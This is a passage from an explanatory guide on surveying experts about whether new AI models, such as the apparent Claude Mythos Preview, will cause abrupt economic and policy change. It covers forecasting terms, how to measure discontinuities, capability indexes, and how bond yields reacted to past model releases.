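# Surveying experts on whether new AI models will cause abrupt economic and policy change

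## What such a survey asks, and for whom

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) collect forecasts, usually as probabilities. One use is to forecast what follows a *capability upgrade*, the deployment of an AI model that can do tasks its predecessors could not do reliably. After an upgrade, the economy and public policy may continue along their existing trends or break from them. Such a break is a *discontinuity*, a change in a measured quantity far larger than expected from its past trend. Its size is the number of months or years of earlier progress it equals. Economists, AI researchers and officials disagree about whether to expect discontinuities.

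The US Federal Reserve has faced this problem repeatedly in 2026. In April a senator questioned Kevin Warsh, then the nominee for Fed chair, about a single new model, Anthropic's Mythos. FedScoop (2026) reported that Wall Street feared the model could throw the financial sector's cybersecurity into chaos. By July the Fed had a task force to survey the pace, reach and economic impact of technologies such as AI, and to work out what they mean for its employment and inflation mandates, according to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026). In November Warsh announced that staff were using stylized models to generate scenarios. He described outcomes ranging from growth persistently above its long-run average to higher unemployment, or a slowdown if AI disappoints investors (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). Warsh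 called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and said that the most accurate scenario was probably one nobody had drawn yet.

Suppose an official at a central bank or finance ministry wants something firmer than scenarios. The next generation of models is six months away, and the official asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether it will cause an abrupt change.

### Three questions in one

The official's question contains three: whether capabilities will jump, whether the economy will jump if they do, and whether policy will change abruptly in response to either. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists and other groups, divides the debate in nearly the same way, except that its policy question is about the best response. A survey needs to ask separately what governments ought to do and what they will do, because an economist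 may think a large retraining programme wise and still give it a 5% chance of becoming law.

The split matters because people can agree on one part and disagree on the next. Take two economists who both see a 40% chance that the coming models will be able to complete a week of skilled office work without help. One of them believes that firms need years to reorganise around a new tool, and puts the chance of an abrupt rise in productivity growth, given such models, at 5%. The other expects software to spread in weeks and says 50%. The general rule for combining the parts, with *C* for the capability jump and *E* for the economic one, is

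P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(not C) × P(E given not C).

If both economists assume an abrupt rise is impossible without the new models, the last term is zero. The cautious economist's estimate is then 0.40 × 0.05, or 2%, and the other's is 20%.

An AI researcher might give the capability jump only a 4% chance but expect an economic jump to follow it half the time. The researcher's total is also 2%, so on a questionnaire that asks only for the total, the researcher and the cautious economist would give the same answer. If the capability jump happens, however, the researcher's probability rises to 50% and the economist's to 5%. An official who had collected only the totals would have no warning of this difference.

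Both views of the economy have some historical support. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. These facts conflict less than they seem to, because the ChatGPT figure measures how quickly people adopted a technology, while the electricity figure measures how long adoption took to raise productivity.

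Some experts seem to disagree only because they are forecasting different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it has measurable effects on society. If an AI researcher predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030, and an economist expects no major effect on jobs until 2045, both may be right.

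Governments can change policy in response to a new AI capability before any economic statistic moves. Worry about what Mythos could do to banks, for example, prompted the senator's question at a confirmation hearing without any change in GDP. A survey must therefore ask about policy under at least two conditions, a jump in capability alone and a jump in both capability and the economy. It must also specify whose policy it means, because a finance ministry that asks whether "policy" will change is asking partly about its own conduct.

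### The basic terms

A *probability forecast* attaches a number to an event, for example a 10% chance that US unemployment will exceed 7% in December 2027. The number means little without *resolution criteria*, the written rule for deciding afterward whether the event happened. In this example, the rule might specify the seasonally adjusted rate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first release for that month. Without such a rule, one respondent may be thinking of that rate and another of a broader measure that includes discouraged workers.

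For quantities, forecasters often give *quantile forecasts*, which are values they think the outcome will fall below with stated probabilities, such as 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone who gives 3.8%, 4.6% and 7% for unemployment at those probabilities has a central guess of 4.6% and believes there is an 80% chance that the true figure will lie between 3.8% and 7%. Unlike a single best guess, these forecasts also show that the person worries mainly about high unemployment, because the gap above 4.6% is three times the gap below it.

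A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. For example, a forecaster might give a 25% chance of unemployment above 7% in December 2027 if a model that can do a week of office work is on sale by that June. If the same forecaster's unconditional forecast is 10%, the 15-point difference can't be treated as the effect of the model, because a world in which such a model appears on time probably differs in other ways too, such as how much companies have invested. Karger and colleagues give the same caution about their own comparison of slow and rapid AI progress.

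*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance, about ten of them will happen. Similarly, about 90% of the forecaster's 90% intervals will contain the true value. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) covers 3,068 forecasts that language models made of results from 39 papers, and the models' intervals contained the true result about as often as they should have. Calibration doesn't prove insight, however. A forecaster who gives every day of the year the local average chance of rain will be well calibrated but of little use for planning a particular day.

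A *superforecaster* is someone who has been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments, usually without special knowledge of the subject. For the economists' survey, Karger and colleagues did not require superforecasters to know about AI. They accepted people who had finished in the top 2% in a year of a tournament funded by US intelligence, or had done very well on the public platform Good Judgment Open.

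### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

A motor insurer does not know which of its customers will crash next year, but it can work out how many will from decades of claims. This is ordinary risk, where the outcome is unknown but the parties accept a model and a set of probabilities. Under *deep uncertainty*, as RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it, the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on at least one of three things: the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

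The official's question raises problems with the model, the probabilities and the values. Karger and colleagues point out that standard economic theory does not determine how rapid technological change affects employment in the short run. Euronews (2026) reports that central bankers now agree that AI matters but disagree about its timing, how it will affect prices, and whether prices will rise or fall first. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. On values, they expect a government official and a venture capitalist to weigh security against innovation differently even when both accept the same forecast.

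Deep uncertainty is different from a wide interval, though the two are easily confused. An expert who is very unsure about GDP growth may still hold a single, coherent set of probabilities, which an analyst can treat as ordinary risk. But if ten experts are each confident and their narrow intervals do not overlap, the official who has to act on their advice faces deep uncertainty. The same questionnaire can contain both kinds of problem. For example, it can cover next quarter's unemployment rate, which is mostly ordinary risk, and the effect on unemployment of a model that nobody has seen, which involves deep uncertainty.

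### What a survey can and cannot deliver

A survey can show the official how many informed people expect a jump, at which step in the reasoning the others disagree, and why. That information is worth paying for. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, and that structured disagreement matters more than consensus. Each kind of disagreement calls for a different next step. More data may settle a dispute about how fast firms adopt AI, but not one about how much unemployment is acceptable in exchange for growth.

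The survey gives the official a degree of belief, not a measured frequency. Anyone can check a weather service's 30% chance of rain against hundreds of earlier days with the same forecast. There are no such cases to check when a panel of economists gives a 30% chance that the next models will double productivity growth. Inviting ten times as many economists would measure the profession's opinion more precisely but would not show whether the profession is right. Experts have no track record on AGI, as Sarma and colleagues stress, and accuracy on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on events without precedent.

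Survey results also go out of date. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2060. In a similar survey a year later, it was 2047, thirteen years earlier. A shift that large is a reason to print the date of the fieldwork next to every number.

Some specialists would go further and keep predictions away from policymakers altogether when uncertainty is deep. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that expert advice based on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions in these conditions. This warning applies fully to a survey reduced to one percentage, but much less to one that reports the spread of answers and the reasons for them, because the reader can then see how much depends on which expert is right.

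### Other instruments

An official with a limited budget may reasonably ask why anyone should run a survey when markets and models already exist.

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance. Prices react to news faster than annual surveys do, and Sarma and colleagues credit such platforms with strong calibration on well-specified, short-term questions. They work poorly for long-term questions because traders' money is tied up until the question resolves, few people trade, and a rich participant with a stake in AI can move the price. The contract also needs a narrow rule for payment, which tends to make its target easier to meet than the outcome the official cares about. The price also doesn't show why traders think the event is likely or unlikely.

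Share and bond prices have far more money behind them, but they are hard to interpret because a price combines the probability of an event, the size of its effect, interest rates and investors' appetite for risk. If a company's shares rise 5% on the release of a new model, investors may see a 5% chance that its profits will double, or they may be sure that profits will rise by 5%. Only the first would suggest that they think abrupt change is possible.

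Formal models handle the step from AI capabilities to economic effects better than surveys do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI automates a growing share of cognitive work while displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations. It uses an assumed path of capabilities to project GDP, wages and unemployment up to 2030. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. Readers can inspect every step in such a model, whereas a survey respondent can leave the steps vague. But the modeller still has to ask experts which path of capabilities to assume and how likely it is. Charles I. Jones, who co-wrote the paper, also co-leads the Fed's task force while on leave from Stanford at Anthropic, so an official who consults both the model and the task force should not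 treat them as independent sources.

Trend extrapolation is the method that takes the least effort. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gives a typical input, the length of software task that the latest models could complete. That length was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies task length by about 3.3 and the faster one by 8. A forecast based on the older rate would have fallen well short because of this *change of slope*, a lasting change in a trend's rate as opposed to a one-off jump in its level. Breeden said that the Bank was surprised again in spring 2026 and should expect more surprises. Extrapolation cannot predict when a trend will break, but the survey still needs a trend as the baseline for measuring any discontinuity.

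Lastly, the official could put the questions to AI systems instead of people. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* cites evidence that they outperform humans at forecasting geopolitical events. In *Prompting for Policy* (2025), a language model playing many different forecasters predicted economic variables about as accurately as a human panel, but the spread among its personas was roughly a hundredth of the spread among the humans. That model's training data ended in October 2023, and a panel of several newer models might vary more. Until someone shows that it does, an AI forecast is best treated as one more response to the survey, because forecasts that barely differ cannot show where experts disagree.

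### The order of the work

Running the survey takes eight steps. The team defines what would count as a discontinuity, briefs respondents on what earlier upgrades did, and writes the questions. It then recruits the respondents, checks their answers for contradictions and sources of disagreement, and combines the forecasts where that is justified. If the forecasts conflict too much to combine, it enters the rival views into a model separately. Finally, it advises the official. The team needs to know from the start which decision the advice is for, because it will be too late to change the questions once the answers are in. A central bank setting interest rates and a ministry planning a retraining programme need forecasts of different quantities over different periods.

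## Defining a discontinuity so that it can be measured

People often disagree about whether a chart shows a break. A survey team can avoid that argument by setting a rule in advance. The most fully worked-out rule comes from AI Impacts, a research group that searched the history of technology for sudden leaps to judge how likely one is in AI.

### The calculation

The procedure in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* comes down to four steps:

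1. Choose a metric, such as the weight of cotton one worker can gin in a day, and find the best value known at each date.
2. Estimate how fast the metric was improving before the new point.
3. Divide the new improvement by that rate. The result is the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce it.
4. Subtract the years that passed since the previous point.

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units and had been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and only five years went by, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In symbols, if the metric goes from *y₀* at time *t₀* to *y₁* at time *t₁*, and the old rate was *r* units a year, the discontinuity *D* is

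D = (y₁ − y₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀).

Many metrics grow by a percentage each year instead of a fixed amount. Suppose the old trend multiplied the metric by *g* every year. After *n* years it would have reached y₀ × gⁿ. Setting this equal to y₁ and taking logarithms gives n = ln(y₁/y₀) / ln(g), so

D = ln(y₁/y₀) / ln(g) − (t₁ − t₀).

When the doubling time is known, a discontinuity is easier to measure by counting doublings. Suppose the length of software task that AI models can complete has been doubling every four months, and a new model raises it from 10 hours to 80 hours four months after its predecessor. That is three doublings, which would take twelve months at the earlier rate but took four, so the model is eight months early.

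The two formulas give different answers. If the metric in the first example had been growing by a third of one percent a year (which is also 2 units a year at 600), the same leap to 800 would be an 81-year discontinuity instead of a 95-year one. Using another type of curve can change the result far more. The SS *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years early on an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years early on a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster. AI Impacts assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly follow something else, and leans towards exponential when in doubt. It uses the average rate between the first and last points of the chosen period and doesn't score a point with fewer than two points before it.

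Because of the subtraction in the last step, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once has a discontinuity of zero. Similarly, a company that releases nothing for a year and then releases a model exactly one year better is on trend, even though its customers would see an abrupt change. The method measures how far progress departs from the trend, so a team that also cares about sudden arrivals needs to record the size of each step separately.

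AI Impacts calls a discontinuity *substantial* if it is at least 10 years and *large* if it is at least 100. It calls a discontinuity *robust* if a researcher judges by eye that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside any plausible continuation. Of the 88 substantial discontinuities that AI Impacts found, only 20 were robust. The others were ahead of a best-guess trend line, but the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to make that very surprising.

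### Jumps, slopes and fast progress

A single number for "how early" may not distinguish a jump in level from a change of slope. In the table, an index starts at 100. Three columns rise by 10 points a year up to year 2, and the last grows by 30% a year throughout.

| Year | Old trend continues | Jump in level | Change of slope | Fast but smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
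| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 169 |
| 3 | 130 | 150 | 140 | 220 |
| 4 | 140 | 160 | 160 | 286 |
| 5 | 150 | 170 | 180 | 371 |

After the jump in year 3, the index stays two years ahead of the old trend. After the change of slope, it is one year ahead in year 3, two in year 4 and three in year 5, so the lead keeps growing even though no single step looks dramatic. Both columns stand at 160 in year 4, so someone who saw only that reading could not tell them apart.

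The last column ends far above the others but contains no discontinuity, because every value fits a constant 30% growth rate. An analyst who fitted a straight line to its first three values would find that the fourth arrived almost six months earlier than the line predicted. Fitting the wrong curve can therefore make fast growth look like a series of small discontinuities.

A new trend takes time to establish. After one leap, AI Impacts keeps the old rate as its best guess and adopts a faster one only after two leaps in a row. A survey that closes soon after a release usually can't establish whether the slope of the trend has changed.

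Past technologies have shown both patterns, sometimes together. In 1987 a new superconducting material put the record temperature 140 years ahead of trend, and the annual rate of improvement then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin. Land speed records showed no discontinuity of more than ten years when measured against a single linear trend, but their rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year around the time jet-propelled cars arrived.

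### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends from 21 areas of technology and found a discontinuity of more than ten years in 20 of them. The share of trends with such a discontinuity depended heavily on the type of metric.

| Type of metric | Example | Trends | Over 10 years | Over 100 years |
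|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | Size of the largest ship | 16 | 13 (81%) | 11 (69%) |
| Technical feature | Brightness of artificial light | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) |
| Product performance | Cotton ginned per worker per day | 6 | 2 (33%) | 0 |
| Rarer categories | Books produced; deaths from syphilis | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) |

A *feature* is one desirable property of a product, while a *performance* measure comes closer to capturing the product's whole purpose. Discontinuities are more common in features, likely partly because a determined builder can push a single feature a long way. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in record heights, but it offered little besides height. Nuclear weapons were roughly 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, which is a feature, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, which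 is a performance measure.

These shares overstate how often ordinary trends contain discontinuities, because AI Impacts picked trends that people had suggested were likely to contain them, and it describes its figures as a loose upper bound. Some of the trends also span centuries, whereas an official usually asks about the next year or two. Large, robust discontinuities occurred about once per thousand years of trend history.

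Economic metrics belong to the categories in which discontinuities were rarer, which include metrics for whole industries and for society. Only one of the eight trends in these categories jumped, which is a weak basis for a forecast. Even if the eight had been a random sample, a standard 95% interval around that share would run from under 1% to 53%. The one trend that jumped appears to be book production, which AI Impacts sampled only every 50 or 100 years. None of the case studies covers GDP, wages or unemployment. The comparison gives some reason to expect fewer discontinuities in economic statistics than in benchmark scores, but it doesn't give survey respondents a probability to start from.

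### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Its size as a discontinuity depends on which of three indexes one uses.

The broadest type of index combines many *benchmarks*, the standard tests on which developers compare AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Both use item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test on one scale. In a common form, the chance that a model of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly is

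P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model can get a score without having taken every test, but the score becomes less certain if few of the tests are hard enough for it.

In the system card for Mythos, the testing report that accompanies the model, Anthropic placed Mythos above the earlier trend but warned of large error bars, because few benchmarks were difficult enough to measure its score precisely. Anthropic published the size of the lead nine days later, in the card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7. A line through eight earlier Anthropic models rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos was 5.8 points above it. At that rate, the lead equals 0.43 years of progress (5.8 divided by 13.6), or about five months.

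The answer depends slightly on the starting point and the date used. On the same index, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counted about six months of progress in the two months since the previous model, a lead of four months. Todd added that allowing another month for a full release would lengthen the gap between models to three months and reduce the lead to three.

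*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses a separate index built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. On this index, Mythos is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about three months ahead. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Epoch AI was less sure about Mythos's ability to find weaknesses. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 baseline in May, but companies had also begun spending far more on the search, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Because the number of reports rises with both ability and spending, it can't show how much the model improved, and economic metrics often have the same problem.

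According to Todd, outside estimates of Mythos's score on Epoch's general index are on trend. These estimates convert Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale, so they are not an independent test. They differ from Anthropic's result partly because they compare Mythos with every developer's models. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was four points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Epoch's index, which left Anthropic room to improve sharply without moving the industry off its trend.

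The threshold matters as well as the metric:

| Index | Estimated lead | 3-month threshold | 6-month threshold | 12-month threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general index | about 5 months | discontinuity | none | none |
| Epoch's cyber index | about 7 months | discontinuity | discontinuity | none |
| Epoch's general index (outside estimates) | about 0 | none | none | none |

AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is too high to be useful here. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, so a new model would have to complete tasks about a billion times longer than its predecessor could. On Epoch's general index, which has recently risen by about 15 points a year, the model would need a lead of about 150 points. The best score rose by only 35 points between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Gemini 3 Pro.

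A better threshold is the time the official needs to prepare. If a ministry takes six months to set up a programme, a capability that arrives six months early leaves it no time to do so. For questions about the economy, the best comparison is usually with the leading model that businesses can buy from any developer, since a firm gains little from a model it cannot use. By that standard, Mythos Preview would not have counted in April, when only selected companies had access to it.

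A more basic objection applies to all of these measurements. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling a model a big leap requires a scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement, and that AI capability has no such scale. Converting points into months helps somewhat, because the team then asks when the old trend would have reached the model's level. But a trend that is straight on one scale may be curved on another, and the two would then give different dates. The team can avoid this problem later by counting how many months ordinary models took to match the one that jumped ahead.

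### The change of slope since 2024

The next models give some evidence on whether Mythos was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Opus 4.7 was only one point above Anthropic's old trend line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi took this as a sign that Mythos was ahead because it was larger. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos's successor, Mythos 5, was only modestly better at cyber tasks. Both results fit a one-off jump better than a faster trend, but a few releases over two months aren't enough to be sure.

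Anthropic's test for acceleration shows how easily a jump can be mistaken for a steeper trend. Anthropic split the trend at a chosen model and compared the slopes before and after. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the model chosen. The highest figure came from splitting the trend at Claude Opus 4.6, the model just before Mythos, so the later slope was that of a line through only two models, released two months apart.

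The evidence for a change of slope in 2024 is much better. Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a new high on its general index between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that met at a break. The best fit put the break in April 2024, with progress of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one runs from 1.3 to 3.1. Two lines did better than one in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra complexity.

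At 1.85 times the old rate, the index gains about ten months on the old trend every year. After two years it is some 20 months ahead, four times the lead that Anthropic measured for Mythos, even if no single release stood out. Asking experts only about sudden jumps would miss the larger of the two changes.

Epoch's first analysis could not have found a jump in 2024, because it forced the two lines to meet. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) removed this constraint by fitting separate lines to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to other models. On three of four metrics, reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth, a set of machine-learning puzzles with strict limits on attempts and tools, showed no acceleration. The other three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where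 developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted the data well, so progress may have been fast but smooth.

The argument resumed in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on the pace of progress at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for other reasonable choices in the analysis, and 1.4 when all developers' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of this.

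Two pseudonymous writers on the forum LessWrong soon offered other interpretations. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the data quite well. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread running since 2024, argued that the 2024 break was OpenAI's and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. In that interpretation, each company sped up once, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice. A survey question about slope therefore has to specify which companies' models it covers.

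A sharp cut-off can also make a trivial difference look important. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's uncertainty was too wide for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. The team should publish the estimate and its interval next to any yes-or-no verdict.

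### Economic discontinuities

AI Impacts' formula works for economic quantities that have a steady trend, but these are noisy enough to need a much higher threshold. Suppose labour productivity, the output per hour of work, grows by an average of 2% a year with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, which is not far from the US record since the Second World War. A year of 3% growth puts productivity six months ahead of trend. If the noise follows a normal distribution, chance alone will produce a year at least that good one time in four. A twelve-month lead requires growth of at least 4%, which chance will still produce about one year in eleven. A two-year lead requires at least 6%, which chance would produce less than once in 200 years.

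A six-month threshold that suits an AI index would produce constant false alarms in productivity data. To avoid this, a change should count as a discontinuity only if it is large enough to matter to the official and larger than, say, 95% of past departures from trend over the same length of time. The second condition serves the same purpose as AI Impacts' "robust" label but depends less on a researcher's judgment.

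The formula fails for quantities that fluctuate without a lasting trend. If unemployment had drifted up by 0.02 points a year, an ordinary half-point rise would count as 25 years of progress. For such quantities, a fixed change over a fixed period works better. The Sahm rule, for example, signals a US recession when the three-month average of unemployment is at least half a point above its low of the previous year. It did so in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed, so a survey about abrupt change should set a higher threshold.

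| Metric | First US figure | Main difficulty | Possible criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | Five to six weeks after the quarter | Large swings; revisions to both output and hours | Growth over two years averages 2 points above the previous ten-year average |
| Real GDP | About four weeks after the quarter | Repeated revisions | Growth over four quarters exceeds 95% of past departures from trend |
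| Unemployment rate | About a week after the month | Recessions with other causes | Three-month average rises by at least 1 point within a year |
| AI developers' revenue | Irregular | Shifts in market share | Combined revenue is six months ahead of trend for two quarters running |

Publication lags make it hard to link an economic change to one model. The first full quarter after the Mythos Preview announcement ran from July to September 2026, and the first GDP estimate for a quarter normally appears about a month after the quarter ends. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, so analysts could not use the third-quarter figure to separate the effects of the two models. Asking about a period, such as the two years after a capability becomes available, is more realistic than asking about a single release.

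Revisions to economic data can change whether a discontinuity appears to have occurred. The first estimate of annualized quarterly US GDP growth eventually changes by more than a percentage point on average. In August 2024 a preliminary revision removed 818,000 jobs from the US payroll count for March of that year. The criterion must therefore specify which version of a figure decides the question. The first release gives a quick answer and is the one markets and ministers react to, but a figure published a year later is a better guide to what happened in the economy.

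Measures closer to the AI industry move sooner, but they can also mislead. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined revenue can accelerate like this even if no single company's growth does. If one company with revenue of 90 triples every year and another with revenue of 10 grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, because the faster company becomes a larger share of the total. Todd suspects that Anthropic's rise relative to OpenAI explains much of the actual acceleration. The team should check each company's growth before it reports a discontinuity in the total.

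A discontinuity can also reverse a trend. According to Todd, the price of renting computing power had been falling by about 30% a year until it rose by 30% in four months. By the exponential formula, that put the price about 13 months behind its earlier trend. The price may have risen because AI had become more useful and so increased demand, or because chips were scarce for some other reason. The criterion needs to record only that the break occurred. Whether AI caused it is a separate question for the experts. If the definition includes the cause, respondents will disagree about whether the break occurred and whether AI caused it at the same time.

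### Policy discontinuities

Policy rarely has a trend to extend. A country may have no law on advanced AI for years and then pass one in an afternoon. Because the old rate of change was zero, the new rate can't be expressed as a multiple of it. Counting laws doesn't help much, because one statute that requires a licence for every new model may matter more than fifty that set up committees. The number of bills introduced does follow a trend, but it measures politicians' attention more than what governments do.

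The team therefore needs an event that either happens or doesn't. The criterion should specify the authority, the legal power, the stage the measure must reach and the deadline. "The government regulates AI" specifies none of these. A better criterion is "By 31 December 2027, a national law is in force that requires government approval before a company releases an AI model", although it still needs the country and the type of model. The team should choose the stage with particular care, because many bills never become law and some laws take effect years after they pass.

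Even a question about an apparently simple event can be ambiguous. Suppose a survey in early 2026 had asked whether anyone would block the release of a new model on safety grounds. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of safety concerns but gave it to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies. One respondent could count this as a blocked release, and another as a limited launch by a company making its own decision. If the official wants to know about government action, the criterion should require a public authority to use a legal power to stop general release for a minimum period, such as 30 days. A separate question can cover voluntary restraint by companies.

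An event also needs a baseline to play the role of the old trend, or every new law will count as abrupt. The existing timetable can be that baseline. An act passed in 2025 that takes effect in 2027 as planned is on schedule, while an emergency order that nobody had proposed when the survey closed is a discontinuity. Before sending out the questions, the team can list all the measures already due, and later count only additions, cancellations and large changes of date.

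An event also works better than a trend for monetary policy. A central bank's interest rate is a number with a long history, but the bank moves it in response to inflation and employment, so extending the past trend does little to predict the next move. The event could be a change at an unscheduled meeting or a move of at least 0.75 percentage points at a scheduled one. The Federal Reserve made four moves of that size in 2022 to fight inflation, so a survey about AI would also have to require that the bank give AI as a reason in its official statement or minutes.

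## What past model releases did to markets, jobs and policy

Experts need to know what happened after earlier capability upgrades before they forecast the effects of the next one. If they rely on memory, one respondent may recall the day Nvidia lost 17% of its value, while another recalls that unemployment hardly moved. The survey team could then mistake a difference in what they remember for a disagreement about the future. A briefing pack sent with the questionnaire gives all respondents the same record.

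### Bond yields

The yield on a government bond is the annual return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it matures. When demand for the bond rises, its price goes up and its yield falls. Yields on long-term US Treasury bonds depend on what investors expect of the whole economy over decades, so a change in yields in response to a model release would suggest that investors think AI matters well beyond the technology industry.

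*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines whether markets react to new AI models. Its July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Some long-term bond yields fell by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had some of the models and news leaked.

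Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025, so a single trading day was often close to several releases. Andrews and Farboodi handled this by estimating all the effects together, in a regression of the form

Δyₜ = Σ αⱼ + εₜ,

where Δyₜ is the change in a yield on day *t* and εₜ is noise. The sum includes one αⱼ for every release that came *j* trading days earlier, with *j* negative for releases still to come. Adding up the α's from 15 days before a release to 15 days after it gives the total change around a typical release.

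Yields also move for many other reasons, so the authors estimated how often chance alone would produce a fall this large. In their permutation test, they picked random trading days as placebo releases, matching the number of real releases in each year, and repeated this 5,000 times. A second test kept the real dates but shifted the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This test allows for laboratories timing their releases in response to each other, but it uses less data because it leaves out releases after early July 2025.

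Andrews and Farboodi also used the forecasting platform Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table shows the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

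| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved later | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

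The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window but weak for the longer one, so the pack should not present the six-week figure as firmly established. The contrast between good and bad news is also weaker in the longer window. In the shorter window, yields tended to fall most around the releases that brought the Metaculus date forward most, but this correlation largely disappeared in the longer one. The results don't depend on any single release, but they lose statistical significance when certain sets of two or three are left out. One of the release dates, 14 March 2023, was four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

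The direction of the change is harder to explain than its size. A textbook approximation for the real interest rate *r* is

r ≈ ρ + γg + p − ½γ²σ²,

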